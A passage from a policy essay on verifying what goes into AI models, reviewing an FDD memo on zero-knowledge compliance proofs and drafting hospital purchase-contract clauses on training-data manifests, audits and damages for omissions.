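The memo recommends that NIST and CISA first write rules for such proofs, including independent review of the checking program and signed input from approved scanning tools. CISA and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, would then run trials in which proofs count as evidence of compliance. Federal buyers would require critical-infrastructure vendors to be able to produce proofs, and the US would work with allies on compatible rules. FDD also suggests that vendors use an SBOM to prove that a product lacks a named flaw, which zkSBOM and TrustBOM are designed to do.

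The trials seem worthwhile, partly because FDD expects company lawyers to advise against relying on a proof until regulators say they accept it. The purchasing requirement looks premature. FDD itself says zero-knowledge proofs have not yet passed the validation that federal agencies need before they can rely on a cryptographic method for compliance, and it concedes that the requirement could shut out smaller vendors. The requirement would also create demand for the kind of system VIA builds.

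### Terms for a contract

The hospital can put its own terms in the purchase contract without waiting for new rules, and a regulator could adapt them as conditions for approving a product. The numbers in this draft are only starting points for negotiation:

1. The developer shall write every manifest entry with the agreed version of the naming program. The manifest shall include known aliases, the members of each collection, the ancestors of each base model, and the makers of all models used, including those that generated training data. The developer shall mark missing information as unknown.
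2. Within five working days of each new version of the agreed hazard list, the developer shall send a proof for every entry or identify the entries that it cannot exclude. Each answer shall give the list's version, date and hash.
3. Before delivery, an independent auditor acceptable to the hospital shall compare the manifest with the training records. The auditor shall sign a statement that gives the commitment, the hash of the weights, and any records that the auditor could not examine.
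4. The hospital may ask about 20 further hazards a year that a recognised authority has announced, and the developer shall answer within two working days. This right lasts for as long as the hospital uses the model. If the developer does not answer, the hospital may treat the model as not cleared and have the auditor inspect the disputed entry.
5. If the developer learns that the manifest omits an ingredient, it shall tell the hospital within three working days and then replace the model or refund the remaining fees. If it omitted the ingredient knowingly, the hospital may end the contract, recover all fees and claim the agreed damages.

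The fifth clause gives the hospital a remedy even if the developer made an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise `dataset:medtext-tools/discharge-corpus@1` as a copy of X. Without this clause, the hospital would have to prove what the developer knew. The remedy for an honest mistake should be mild, because a severe one would give the developer a strong reason to hide an omission instead of reporting it.

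Damages for a deliberate omission have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If leaving X off the manifest gains the developer an amount G, and the chance of discovery is p, then damages of F deter it only if

pF > G.

Suppose G is €2 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the damages would have to exceed €20 million, which few suppliers would accept in a contract with one hospital. If a thorough audit raises the chance to 50%, damages above €4 million are enough.
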